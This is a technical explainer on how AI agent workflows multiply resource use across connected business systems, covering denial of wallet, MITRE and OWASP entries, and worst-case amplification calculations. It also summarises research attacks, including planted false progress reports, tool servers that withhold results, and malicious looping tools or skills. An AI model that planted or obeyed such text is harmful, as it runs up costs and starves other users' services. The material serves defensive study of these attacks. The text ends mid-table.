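# Cascading resource consumption in AI agent workflows across connected enterprise systems: how it happens and how to contain it

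## What a cascade of resource consumption is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and decides whether to continue. Companies connect agents to the systems their staff use, such as ticketing systems, customer databases, search indexes and email. One request can then cause many calls to the model, each of which can cause further work in the connected systems. A cascade of resource consumption occurs when this work grows far beyond what the request needed and spreads into systems that other people and programs depend on. The cause may be a deliberate attack, a software fault or an agent that keeps working after its task is complete.

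### The agent loop

A language model only reads text and produces text. It cannot query a database or send an email. The software that runs the agent, known as the host, does these things on the model's behalf, in a loop:

1. The host assembles the model's input from the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to an outside function or service.
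3. If the output is a tool call, the host executes it and receives a result.
4. The host adds the result to the input and calls the model again.

Each call to the model is a turn. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the host stops it. A programmer can usually tell from the code how many database queries an ordinary script will make, but the number an agent makes depends on what the model outputs at each turn, which depends on what the tools returned. Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources, so adding another system to the loop takes little effort.

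For example, a support employee might ask an agent to settle a complaint from a customer the company charged twice. In the first turn, the model requests the ticket, and the host fetches it from the ticketing system. In the second, the model requests the customer's payments from the customer database, and in the third it searches an index of company policies for the refund rules. It emails the customer in the fourth turn and closes the ticket in the fifth. In the sixth, it reports back to the employee, and the run ends. The request takes six model calls and five tool calls.

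Those five tool calls trigger more work. Closing the ticket may trigger a satisfaction survey and an update to the sales system, and the search may run on several servers at once. A downstream service is any system that does work because of a tool call, directly or through another service.

Small changes can make the same request consume far more resources. If the customer database returns an error, the model may repeat the query each time it fails. If the policy search returns forty old tickets, the model may open them one by one. Email can create an unintended loop in which the customer's mailbox sends an automatic reply, the ticketing system files it as a new ticket, and that ticket starts the agent again. Each step in the loop looks legitimate to an administrator who examines it in isolation.

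Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told the software security firm ReversingLabs that one user request can become dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated model calls, queries to outside APIs (the interfaces through which one program calls another), code execution and new cloud workloads. This is an estimate, not a measurement, but the lower end is easy to reach. In the example, opening forty tickets at one per turn takes more than forty model calls.

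### What runs out, and who pays

Model providers measure usage in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are the most visible cost of an agent, but several other resources can run out first.

| Resource | What uses it up in the complaint example | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | Every turn, since the host sends the accumulated text again | The model provider rejects or delays further calls |
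| Money | Tokens, paid searches, cloud servers that start automatically | The account reaches its cap or, without a cap, the bill keeps growing |
| API quotas | Each call to the ticketing or customer system | The system rejects calls, including calls from the company's other programs |
| Database capacity | Repeated or very broad queries | Everyone's queries slow down |
| Worker time | Processes that wait for a slow tool | Other jobs sit in the queue |

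A quota here means a cap that a downstream service sets on requests from a user, application or organisation. Use of one resource can rise without a similar rise in the others. A single query that scans the entire customer table uses almost no tokens but may put a heavy load on the database, so an alert on the model account would not detect it.

Who bears the loss depends on the contract. A company that operates its own agent and pays by the token bears it itself. A software provider that sells an agent for a flat monthly fee collects the same fee whether a run takes six turns or six hundred, but pays for every turn. The loss can also fall on people who have nothing to do with the agent. For example, if the agent uses up the organisation's daily quota in the customer system, the accounting department's nightly export fails. In the last two cases, the person who made the request may notice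 nothing and has no reason to stop.

### Overload, denial of wallet and theft

Three kinds of harm are easy to confuse here, and they call for different responses.

Overload slows or stops a service, and causing it deliberately is a denial-of-service attack. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, lists an AI version called Denial of AI Service, in which an attacker floods a system with requests, or crafts inputs that require heavy and useless computation, to degrade the service or shut it down.

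Denial of wallet is an attack that makes the victim pay for needless metered work, whether or not the service goes down.

Theft of computing is different because the attacker wants the output. Someone who steals a company's model API key uses it to run their own jobs, and the company's bill is a side effect. MITRE calls this resource hijacking and separates it from attacks meant to harm the victim financially.

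The first remedy for a stolen key is to revoke it. An overloaded service has to turn requests away, and runaway spending needs a cap. These problems can occur together. MITRE notes that attacks meant to raise costs can also saturate queues and cause an outage, and a thief can use a stolen key just to run up charges. An agent that loops by accident produces the same bill as an attack, though it is not strictly a case of denial of wallet. In the first hour, responders will often not know which problem they are facing, so they need controls that can slow or stop consumption whatever the cause.

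### The origin of "denial of wallet"

The term "denial of wallet" comes from serverless computing, a form of cloud hosting in which a developer uploads small functions and the provider runs them on demand, charging for the time each run takes. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the attack as the intentional, mass and continual invocation of such functions, which exhausts the victim's finances through inflated bills. They found the term in an earlier report on serverless risks by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and they list older names such as "financial exhaustion attack" and "denial of capital". The idea goes back at least to a 2008 blog post by Christofer Hoff on "economic denial of sustainability", cited in *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures*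 (2025).

Automatic scaling makes the attack possible. A conventional server has a fixed capacity, so a flood of requests takes it down and the bill stops growing. A serverless platform adds capacity to meet the flood, so the service stays up and the owner pays for every run. Attackers can also make each run longer. At the time, providers billed in units of 100 milliseconds and commonly stopped a function after five minutes, so a request that kept a function busy until the timeout was billed as 3,000 units, compared with one unit for a quick request.

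Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded denial-of-wallet attack when they wrote, so they worked out what one might look like from denial-of-service methods. Two of their arguments apply directly to agents. First, an attack meant to run up a bill can be slow. A program they call a "leech" can trigger functions indefinitely at a rate too low for a firewall's limits to catch. If the limits adapt to recent traffic, the attacker can raise the rate gradually until the inflated level counts as normal. Second, timeouts and throttling reduce the bill by refusing work, which turns denial of wallet into denial of service. A cap on an agent has the same drawback, because legitimate users also lose the service once an attacker has used up the allowance.

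In the serverless attack, each charge requires another invocation, and someone can count the traffic as it enters the system. With an agent, consumption can grow inside the workflow after a single request. Prompt Security's *Denial of Wallet in AI*, a security vendor's guide, gives the examples of an agent that retries a failing tool call indefinitely and one that delegates the same work to several other agents.

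### MITRE's definitions

MITRE classifies attacks that raise a victim's costs as Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034). On 30 March 2026 it added three sub-techniques, which differ in how the attacker does this.

| Sub-technique | What the attacker does | Where the work multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive Queries (AML.T0034.000) | Sends ordinary, cheap queries in great numbers | At the entrance to the service |
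| Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001) | Sends a few inputs that are costly to process, for instance very long ones or ones that require complex reasoning | Inside the model |
| Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002) | Gets the agent to make expensive tool calls or to delegate tasks to itself | In the agent's loop and the systems behind it |

MITRE's full definition of Agentic Resource Consumption covers an adversary who coerces an agent into making computationally expensive tool calls that waste resources and use up API budgets. The adversary can do this through prompt injection, which puts instructions in text that the model reads, or by poisoning the data that a tool returns. The agent may then make unnecessary API queries, call many different tools, or fan out, starting many further calls from one. The definition also includes self-delegation loops, in which the agent keeps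 assigning itself new tasks until the system stalls.

A limit on requests per minute works against Excessive Queries because the number of requests is what grows. The same limit may register only one request from one employee during Agentic Resource Consumption, because the attacker can leave poisoned text in a document or ticket instead of contacting the agent.

MITRE rates all three sub-techniques "Feasible", below the grades "Demonstrated" and "Realized" that it gives to other techniques. *ATLAS* catalogues what adversaries do and excludes accidental loops, so this rating is not evidence that runaway agents are rare. The effects it lists for Cost Harvesting are also mainly on the computing, storage, queues and graphics processors of the victim's AI service. A company that wants to protect its ticketing system or customer database has to extend the definition to those systems itself.

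### OWASP's "Unbounded Consumption"

OWASP ranks the ten most serious risks in applications built on large language models. The last entry in the 2025 edition, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, describes an application that lets users run the model excessively and without control. It lists the consequences as denial of service, economic loss, degraded service and the theft of a model by copying its behaviour. It also gives seven examples, including denial of wallet.

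The OWASP entry recommends fifteen controls. Several, such as watermarking, address model theft rather than cascades. The relevant ones include limits on input size, rate limits and user quotas, timeouts, monitoring for unusual consumption, and restrictions on the model's access to internal services and APIs. Only the tenth, a limit on the number of queued actions and total actions, applies directly to the agent loop. The rest of the entry mostly covers users who send too much, with little about agents that take too many actions in response to a single request.

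OWASP (2026) published the next edition on 3 August 2026 and moved Unbounded Consumption from tenth place to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the document, the new entry shifts the emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where attackers can use crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows to trigger very expensive computation "at negligible cost to themselves". MITRE describes the same weakness in software generally as a failure to control situations in which an adversary can cause excessive resource use without investing equivalent work.

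Invicti reports that OWASP no longer considers a limit on the number of requests sufficient and now calls for token-based cost controls, spending caps, and agent-level circuit breakers. A circuit breaker stops further calls once a measured condition, such as spending or error rate, passes a threshold. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the advice on quotas and restricted access to internal services remains. Cohen's list in ReversingLabs is more specific to agents and adds budgets for each user and session, as well as limits on agent steps, tool calls, and how much may run at the same time.

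OWASP based three quarters of the new ranking on a vote of practitioners and one quarter on incident data. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them by type of risk. Of these records, 6,639 contained enough detail. ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgment, but wanted the data to change an entry's rank where the two were far apart.

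On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, which OWASP attributes to teams' efforts to stop it. Runaway consumption probably leaves few public records because a company whose own agent ran up a large bill overnight has no vulnerability to report and little wish to publicise the matter. Runaway consumption's move to sixth place is therefore better evidence that practitioners are worried than of how often cascades happen.

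Invicti also describes how OWASP distinguished two of its lists in 2026. The list for language models covers a model used as a component of an application. The list for agentic applications, first published in December 2025, covers a model that can act using tools and memory, and it includes a separate entry on cascading failures. The complaint-handling agent falls under both lists, and OWASP advises reading them together.

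Both editions leave the model itself with little of the responsibility for stopping. In the announcement of the new list, OWASP (2026) quotes its founder, Steve Wilson, who wants security teams to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what it can do. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, doubts that more gates will help. An agent generates its behaviour afresh in every run, Maccherone told ReversingLabs, and nobody can approve in advance behaviour that does not yet exist. I̶t̶ ̶

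is a fair objection to any control that must judge whether an action is sensible. A counter of turns or tokens makes no such judgment. The host can end a run at its fiftieth turn without knowing what the agent was trying to do, although it will also end the occasional honest task that needed fifty-one.

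## Calculating how far one request can multiply

Even if a host ends a run at its fiftieth turn, the load on the customer database depends on how much work each turn can start. An operator can calculate the worst case in advance from the settings of the agent and the services behind it. Four things multiply: the text that the host resends to the model every turn, the requests that one tool call starts, the agents that one agent starts, and the retries when a service fails.

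### Drawing the workflow as a graph

*Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) represents a workflow as a directed graph, with agents as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. To calculate load, the graph also needs the tools and downstream services:

1. Draw a node for each agent, tool and downstream service. Include services that the agent reaches only indirectly, such as the survey tool that runs when a ticket closes.
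2. Draw an arrow from each caller to everything it can call.
3. On each arrow, write the largest number of calls that one arrival at the caller can send along it, including repeated attempts.
4. Mark every cycle, that is, every path of arrows that leads back to where it began.
5. Multiply the numbers along each path from the user's request to a service. Where several paths reach the same service, add the results.

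Each number must be a limit that some program enforces, because last month's average describes only normal use. An arrow with no enforced limit is labeled "unlimited", which makes the worst case for every service beyond it unlimited too. The unit matters as much as the number. If each agent may start three others in a whole run, two levels of delegation produce up to 13 agents, including the first. If each may start three per turn and has 40 turns, two levels produce up to 14,521.

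Published models of such graphs usually exclude cycles. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) models services as a graph without cycles and attaches a retry policy to each edge. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) does the same for model calls and tool calls, and leaves out loops and agents that start other agents. Without cycles, every path ends, so the product along it is finite.

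Real agent workflows have cycles. One is the agent's own loop, which the host's turn limit bounds. Another can form when two agents are able to pass work back and forth. A cycle can also run through the business systems, as when the automatic email reply becomes a new ticket and starts the agent again. This kind is easy to miss, and a limit of 40 turns per run does not bound it, because each pass starts a new run with a fresh count. Bounding it requires a counter that carries over from one run to the next; otherwise, someone has to remove one of the arrows in the cycle. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* advises keeping possible cycles out of the path of user requests, partly because traffic between servers at the same level can rise when the system is already failing.

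### Repeated input

Suppose that the first input has P tokens and that every tool result adds T. Since the host sends the whole history again each time, the second turn processes P + T tokens, the third P + 2T, and the Nth P + (N − 1)T. The total over N turns is

**N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T**

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for runs in which the host keeps every result. With P = 4,000 and T = 1,000, ten turns use 85,000 input tokens and 40 turns use 940,000. Quadrupling the turns multiplies the tokens by about eleven because the second term grows with the square of N. Tool results account for 45,000 of the tokens in the ten-turn run and 780,000 in the 40-turn run.

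The formula assumes that all results are equally long and ignores the model's own output, which is also added to the history. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) includes separate terms for the model's reasoning and the text of its tool calls, and reaches the same quadratic worst case. Zhang and colleagues also checked the basic mechanism by adding 400 tokens of padding to every result. The next three calls carried 404, 812 and 1,214 extra tokens.

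P grows with the number of connected systems because the host sends a description of every available tool. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that prompt size grows roughly in proportion to the number of enabled tools. If a new connection adds 2,000 tokens of descriptions to each turn, a 40-turn run takes 80,000 more tokens, even if the agent never uses that connection.

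Hosts and providers reduce the cost of repeated input mainly through caching and summarising. With caching, the provider stores its processing of text it has received and charges less when that text appears again, but the number of tokens stays the same. Summarising reduces the number of tokens. The table shows the effect of both on the example, and of a simple cap on how many results the host keeps. It assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and leaves out the cost of writing the summaries.

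| Treatment of earlier tool results | 10 turns | 40 turns | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, no caching | 85,000 | 940,000 | 11.1× |
| Keep everything, with caching (in full-price tokens) | 20,200 | 132,700 | 6.6× |
| Shorten each older result to 200 tokens | 56,200 | 347,200 | 6.2× |
| Keep only the last five results | 75,000 | 345,000 | 4.6× |

Shortening each result makes the squared term smaller, but a fixed cap on the history removes it entirely. *Total Cost of Agency* (2026) derives the same difference for a chain of agents that pass on their outputs. Growth is quadratic when each agent receives all earlier outputs and linear when a cap applies. The paper derives both results analytically, but its experiments cover only the capped case.

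These savings have drawbacks. A cap can discard a fact the agent still needs, and the agent may then use more turns to fetch it again. Summarising changes the earlier text, so the next call can reuse less of the cache. If a model writes the summary, that adds another model call.

### Fan-out and delegation

In the constructed example, one tool call makes five backend requests. A customer search might read the account, payments, contracts, tickets and emails. The turn counter counts this as one turn, and the model receives one combined result.

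The example also assumes one tool call per turn, as in the MCP performance study's benchmarks, where the model waited for each result before making the next call. Some hosts accept several calls per turn. If a host accepts three, the arrow from the agent to its tools is labeled 3, and every figure beyond it triples.

Delegation increases the number of agents working on a request. If the first agent starts three others and each of those starts three more, there are 13 agents in all (1 + 3 + 9). At 40 turns each, they take 520 turns. A third level of delegation would bring the total to 40 agents.

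Each of the 13 agents has its own history, so the squared term applies to 40 turns at a time. Together they process up to 13 × 940,000 = 12.2 million input tokens. A single agent that took all 520 turns would process 137 million, and its last input would be 523,000 tokens long. Many models could not accept an input that long, so the run would stop or the host would have to shorten the history. Delegation avoids this limit. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) shows that the length of a model's input limits how many reports one agent can read, but a tree in which each agent has b children still reaches b^L agents at level L, because no agent reads more than b reports.

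### Retries

When a request fails, the program that sent it often tries again. If several layers of software do this independently, their attempts multiply. Suppose a tool server calls a gateway, the gateway calls the customer system, and the customer system calls its database. Each of the three callers tries up to three times. If the database is down, the customer system tries three times and then reports failure to the gateway. The gateway calls the customer system again, which causes three more attempts on the database. The tool server retries the gateway in the same way, so one request produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts on the database.

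The word "retries" causes mistakes in this calculation because some people count the first attempt and others do not. In Google's example, each of three layers makes a first attempt and three retries, so one user action produces 64 attempts on the database (4³). The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers with "three retries at each layer" and gives 243 times the load (3⁵), which is correct if the three include the first attempt. If they do not, the load is 1,024 times (4⁵). In AWS's *Retry behavior*, which documents the retry settings in Amazon's client libraries, a maximum of 3 means one request and up to two retries. The default maximum for the DynamoDB database is 4.

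An agent can also repeat a failed tool call when the model's next output requests it again. Each repetition uses a turn, so the turn limit already covers it and the calculation needs no separate factor.

Retries of the model call need their own factor in the calculation. The software that *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes tries a failing request three times in each of six rounds, so one turn can send 18 requests to the model provider unless an overall deadline ends the episode first. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test framework for web-searching agents, has a retry setting of 5 for model requests, allows two attempts at a failed batch process, and resumes from a saved checkpoint up to three times. It does not retry web requests, but returns the error to the model. An operator has to check each layer separately, because a factor that applies to model calls may not apply to tools.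 A program that restarts a failed run from the beginning doubles the request count for every layer below it.

### The worst case in the example

The table traces one user request through the graph. It gives an upper bound on what the settings permit, not a forecast.

| Step | Largest number per arrival | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| User's request starts agents | 13, through delegation | 13 agents |
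| Each agent takes turns | 40 | 520 turns |
| Each turn makes tool calls | 1 | 520 tool calls |
| Each tool call makes backend requests | 5 | 2,600 backend requests |
| Tool server tries the gateway | 3 | 7,800 attempts |
| Gateway tries the customer system | 3 | 23,400 attempts |
| Customer system tries the database | 3 | 70,200 attempts |

A normal run of one agent, with ten turns and no retries, makes 10 × 5 = 50 requests to the database. The worst case is 520 × 5 × 27 = 70,200 requests. If someone mistakenly configures all three callers for three retries instead of three attempts, each caller can make four attempts, and the worst case rises to 520 × 5 × 64 = 166,400.

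The count of 70,200 is slightly too high even as an upper bound, because an agent that finishes normally makes no tool call in its last turn, and a call that starts another agent sends nothing to the database. The count also applies only if all five backend requests go to the same database. If they went to five different databases, each database would receive at most 14,040 attempts.

Factors multiply when each unit of one starts several units of the next, as when each turn sends several backend requests and each request takes several attempts. Counts from separate branches are added, so the example can multiply 13 agents by 40 turns only because every agent has the same limit. If the four agents in the upper two levels could take 40 turns each and the nine at the bottom only ten each, the total would be 160 + 90 = 250 turns. If all 13 agents shared a single allowance of 40 turns, delegation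 would add no turns, and the upper bound on database attempts would fall to 5,400.

Repeated input needs a separate calculation because it raises the number of tokens but adds no database attempts. One tool call can cause up to 135 database attempts, 27 for each of its five backend requests. These attempts use no model tokens, since the model receives only the final result or error.

### Why the maximums seldom coincide

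A backend request causes 27 attempts only if the first 26 fail, because the layers stop retrying as soon as one succeeds. If the database fails attempts at random, the expected number of attempts per request is 2 at a 50% failure rate and about 9.4 at 90%. At a 50% failure rate, the full 2,600 backend requests would therefore produce about 5,200 attempts.

Mehan and Saluja compared calculated bounds with a simulation of a chain of five services, each with three retries, under three patterns of failure. Their formula raises the amplification at one layer to the power of the number of failing layers, and it predicted peaks of 1.88, 6.42 and 10.3 times the normal load. In the simulation, the load rose to only 1.18, 1.19 and 1.34 times normal, mainly because full queues rejected further requests, which the formula leaves out. Delays between attempts also spread the load over time. They concluded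 that the bound holds but would overstate the load several times over if used as a forecast. Even with this smaller increase, retries cut the share of successful requests from 55.4% to 41.5% in the worst of the three patterns.

On a real cloud platform, the average number of retries also depends heavily on the retry policy. *RetryGuard* (Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.09, 1.08 and 0.52 retries per request for three AWS policies at 150–200% load. Some client libraries stop retrying when failures persist. A client using the current AWS standard mode starts with 500 credits and spends 14 on each retry after a temporary error, so if nothing succeeds, it makes 35 retries and then stops. If the customer system reached its database through one such client, the bound of 70,200 would fall to 23,435.

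Agents do not necessarily use all their turns when a tool fails, either. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) examined 1,302 calls affected by injected faults. In one of the three agent systems, the agent switched to another tool after 68% of failures and retried after 21%. The faults did not significantly change the total number of tool calls in any of the three systems. The longest series of retries was 12. The faults involved no attacker, so the result gives little reassurance about an agent that someone is deliberately keeping busy.

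The highest token count and the highest number of database attempts also tend not to occur in the same run, because a database that is down returns short error messages. With 100 tokens per error instead of 1,000 per result, a 40-turn run uses 238,000 input tokens instead of 940,000. But failures can increase token use if they prolong the run. The MCP performance study found error loops in which each failed call caused the host to send the full history again, until the input approached the model's limit.

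### Comparing amplification factors

An amplification factor is resource use during an attack or fault divided by a stated baseline. In the constructed example, the factor varies greatly depending on which resource and baseline are chosen.

| Resource | Worst case | Baseline | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database attempts | 70,200 | 50, in the normal run | 1,404× |
| Input tokens | 12.2 million | 85,000, in the normal run | 144× |
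| Turns | 520 | 10, in the normal run | 52× |
| Database attempts | 70,200 | 2,600, with the same 13 agents but no retries | 27× |

All four factors are correct, but quoting only "1,404×" or only "27×" would mislead readers about the others. Two factors are comparable only if they measure the same resource at the same place, against the same baseline and under the same limits.

The same increase in tokens gives a larger factor when the baseline is small. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a factor of 658 for an attack through a malicious tool server, in which the model produced 57,255 output tokens per query instead of 87. The smallest factor in the paper is 65.5, for a model that produced 85,037 tokens instead of 1,298. That factor is about a tenth of the first, but the attack used almost 50% more output tokens. Both factors exclude input tokens, so they don't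 measure the effect of repeated input.

The largest factor in *Persistent Billable State* is 14,293, the ratio of an entire session's input tokens to those of its first call. Even an ordinary run has a high factor by this measure because it has several turns. The normal ten-turn run in the example scores 21. In a separate four-turn test, Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks cost only 1.25 and 1.31 times as much as a matching benign run on two providers. These results do not conflict, because they come from different tests and one counts tokens while the other counts money.

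The limit experimenters set on an agent's run can also determine the factor they measure. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that keeps an agent checking whether some background work has finished. On one business task, the agent made 200 tool calls instead of five, a factor of 40, and stopped because it had reached its limit of 200 iterations. In another experiment on the same benchmark, with a limit of 40 turns, it made 40 calls instead of four, a factor of 10. A higher limit might have produced a higher factor in either case.

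In the 40-turn experiment, two reasonable baselines give different factors for the same attacked run. Compared with the original task, the factor is 10, which measures the full effect of the attack. The second baseline is a run with the attacker's tool and prompt in which the background work had already finished. The agent made five calls in that run, so the factor is 8, which measures only the effect of the unfinished work.

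Yu and colleagues count tool calls on most benchmarks, API requests on one, and elapsed seconds on another. Their highest factor, 93.88, is for API requests, which rose from 29 to about 2,720. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports factors of up to 50.2 for the length of a guardrail's reasoning before it decides, where a guardrail is a model that checks an agent's actions. An administrator can't estimate the load on a customer database from either figure, and needs three numbers for that database: how many requests it receives in a normal run, the most the settings allow, and the most it can handle.

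## How attackers make an agent keep calling tools

An attacker can try to push every factor in a workflow to its maximum, which a fault rarely does. The number of turns is the obvious target, because anything that delays the model's final answer keeps the agent working.

A customer can make an agent keep calling tools through the request they write. A stranger can do it by planting text in a web page, email or document that the agent will read, and a publisher can do it through a tool or set of instructions that the company installs. A compromised agent can pass the problem on to other agents. Programming errors can also cause endless loops without an attacker.

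Many of these attacks are hard to notice because the agent still completes the user's task. Users have no wrong answer to complain about, so even a fiftyfold increase in resource use appears only in the usage records.

### Misleading the agent about its progress

The model uses the text it receives to judge whether a task is complete, and some of this text comes from outside. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack on this judgment "termination poisoning". The paper assumes an attacker who knows the agent's type of task and can place text in at least one source the agent will read, but who cannot see the agent's instructions or watch it run. The attacker plants text that makes the model judge the task unfinished, such as a false progress report, an invented order from an authority, or requirements that depend on each other in a circle.

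The researchers first tried ten hand-written strategies on eight models, using 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and other tools. On average, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps as they did without the attack. The researchers then built a program that probes a model's weaknesses in eight short runs and writes text to suit the model and the task. This raised the average to 3.57 times, with a peak of 25 times. Within 20 attempts, the program at least doubled the number of steps for 86.3% of model and task combinations.

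Tasks with a checkable answer were harder to prolong. Text that claimed authority multiplied the steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only by 1.68 on mathematics. Much office work has no checkable answer. A request to research a customer, for example, has no natural end. The experiment used simulated tool results, so it measures how long agents continue but provides little evidence of how much the extra calls would consume in a real system.

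In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) made the model reason for longer at each turn. A short planted text leads the agent to a page the attacker controls. The page contains a demanding problem and instructions that encourage lengthy reasoning from then on. Because the host resends the whole history at every turn, a single visit affects all later turns.

In a shopping task, the attack increased the time an agent running on Llama 3.1 70B took from 30 seconds to 325 and made it write 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens. The agent's accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 95% without the attack. Across shopping, email and operating-system agents on three models, the attack multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by 5.1 to 10.8.

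These figures apply only once the agent has reached the page. Li and colleagues estimate overall success by multiplying the chance that the trigger works by the chance that the agent then processes the page. The result is about 87% for the shopping agent on Llama, where the attacker had full access to the model, and about 48% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the attacker could reach only through its API. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the search for a trigger cost $9.75 in API fees, and the search for an effective page took 900 runs of the agent. Both models are several generations old, so the success rates may not hold for current ones.

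An attacker who is also the user doesn't need to plant text. In *Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, 2026), the attacker only rewrites a request so that it keeps its meaning but leads the agent along a longer path, and the platform bears the extra cost. The experiments covered six models, 12 tools and four agent frameworks.

### A tool server that withholds its result

A company that connects its agent to an outside tool server gives the server's operator a more direct way to prolong a run. In the attack that Zhou and colleagues tested, the operator controls only the description of the tool's inputs and the messages that the server returns, both of which the agent reads. The function names and definitions stay the same, and the operator has no access to the agent, the model or the user's request.

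The altered server delays the result by presenting the procedure as a series of stages, and it requires a very long argument with every call. If the agent shortens the argument, the server requests the full version again. After the last stage, the server returns the correct result, and the agent's answer to the user shows no sign of the extra calls.

Earlier attacks tried to make a model write one very long reply, so the limit on reply length also limited the damage. In this attack, the limit applies separately to each call. The experiments allowed six tool calls and up to 16,384 tokens per reply, or 98,304 tokens for six replies of maximum length. The highest average for any model was 90,298 tokens. A step limit of ten calls would not have interrupted this attack, because it makes only a few calls and uses a very large number of tokens in each.

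Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 464 queries from two tool-use benchmarks, with 185 tool servers. They used a search program to look for small wording changes that made the attack more reliable. In 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and benchmark, the attack prolonged the exchange and the model still answered correctly. Without the attack, the models answered 84% to 100% of queries correctly. With the attack, average output was above 57,000 tokens in every case and usually above 60,000. The attack increased output by a factor of up to 658.

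The attack worked without the search program but was more effective with it. On one model, a fixed, hand-written version succeeded in 51.3% of queries and produced 37,425 tokens on average, compared with 80.5% and 65,273 tokens for the optimised version.

The attack also cut the throughput of a separate, harmless workload running on the same machine by 35% to 66%, depending on the model and benchmark. The long exchanges took up much more of the memory in which graphics processors keep the text of active requests. Peak use rose from typically below 1% to between 35% and 74%. In one case, energy use rose from 5.6 watt-hours to about 3,160 watt-hours.

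Two safety models that examined the full record of each run for harmful content, and a prompt instructing the model to check its own behaviour, flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. This is to be expected, since the text contains nothing harmful and the answer is right. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited resource use, but the attack tended to consume as much as the cap allowed.

All of this ran in an emulator with fixed tool results, and each task needed only one tool and one request. An important restriction was that the agent could not run code or use other programs to shorten the work.

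### Tools that send the agent in circles

A loop can also form when no single tool looks excessive. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 malicious tools on three servers to an agent's normal collection. Some of the tools require repeated text, others lead the agent through a series of checks, and the rest add side tasks. Their descriptions and replies direct the agent from one tool to the next until it returns to one it has already used. The researchers used trivial logic and did not optimise it for a particular model. An attacker needs only to publish the tools where a company might find and register them.

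The researchers tried the tools in two kinds of agent. The first was a general-purpose agent with 100 normal tools, which answered questions in science, mathematics and programming. With the 14 extra tools, total token use rose by factors between 1.04 and 14.59. The second was Qwen-Code, a coding assistant in real use, with 44 normal tools and seven programming problems that every model could solve without the attack. There, three of the five models had far higher factors:

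| Model in the coding assistant | Tokens without the attack | Tokens with the attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4× |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3× |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4× |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5× |

MiniMax-M2 has the highest factor, but GLM-4.6 used about five times as many tokens as MiniMax-M2 under attack, and total token use matters more to whoever pays the bill. The attack also increased MiniMax-M2's running time from 82 seconds to 2,260.

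The agents' loose limits are part of the explanation. Each session could last 1,000 rounds, with chains of up to 20 tool calls in each, and some runs ended only when they exhausted their computing budget. Lee and colleagues did not test stricter limits. They used only open-weight models because attacking a commercial service this way could breach its terms of use.

This attack is easier to notice than the one through a single server because it can worsen results, which a company might see before it sees the bill. Accuracy barely changed for most models on a set of science questions, but three models' scores on one programming benchmark fell from 30–41% to below 10%. When a run of the coding assistant exhausted its budget, it produced no output.

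The attack was usually at least as strong when the 14 malicious tools were mixed with 100 normal ones as when they were alone. On the science questions, for example, GLM-4.7 used 10.8 times its normal tokens with the mixed collection and 6.1 times with only the malicious tools. The researchers suspect that normal calls between the malicious ones make the repetition less regular, but they did not test this. They also tried a technique that discourages the model from second-guessing itself. Shortening the reasoning at each step does not help much when the attack increases the number of steps, and one model still used 15.4 times its normal tokens.

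### Why the factors shrink in a deployed agent

The emulator results don't show how a withheld result would affect an agent that can use a full set of programs. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users extend with skills. A skill is a package of written instructions for a type of task, often with a small program attached. The attacker publishes a malicious skill, and the victim installs it and pays for the model.

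The mechanism resembles the altered tool server. The skill's program releases the correct result only after the agent has completed several verification stages, each with a long argument. The revised version of the paper covers three models at three levels of intensity, with costs at July 2026 prices. The table gives median figures for the most intense level:

| Model | Input tokens, normal → attacked | Output tokens, normal → attacked | Cost, normal → attacked |
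|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 → 218,697 (16.40×) | 267 → 1,273 (4.77×) | $0.02 → $0.29 |
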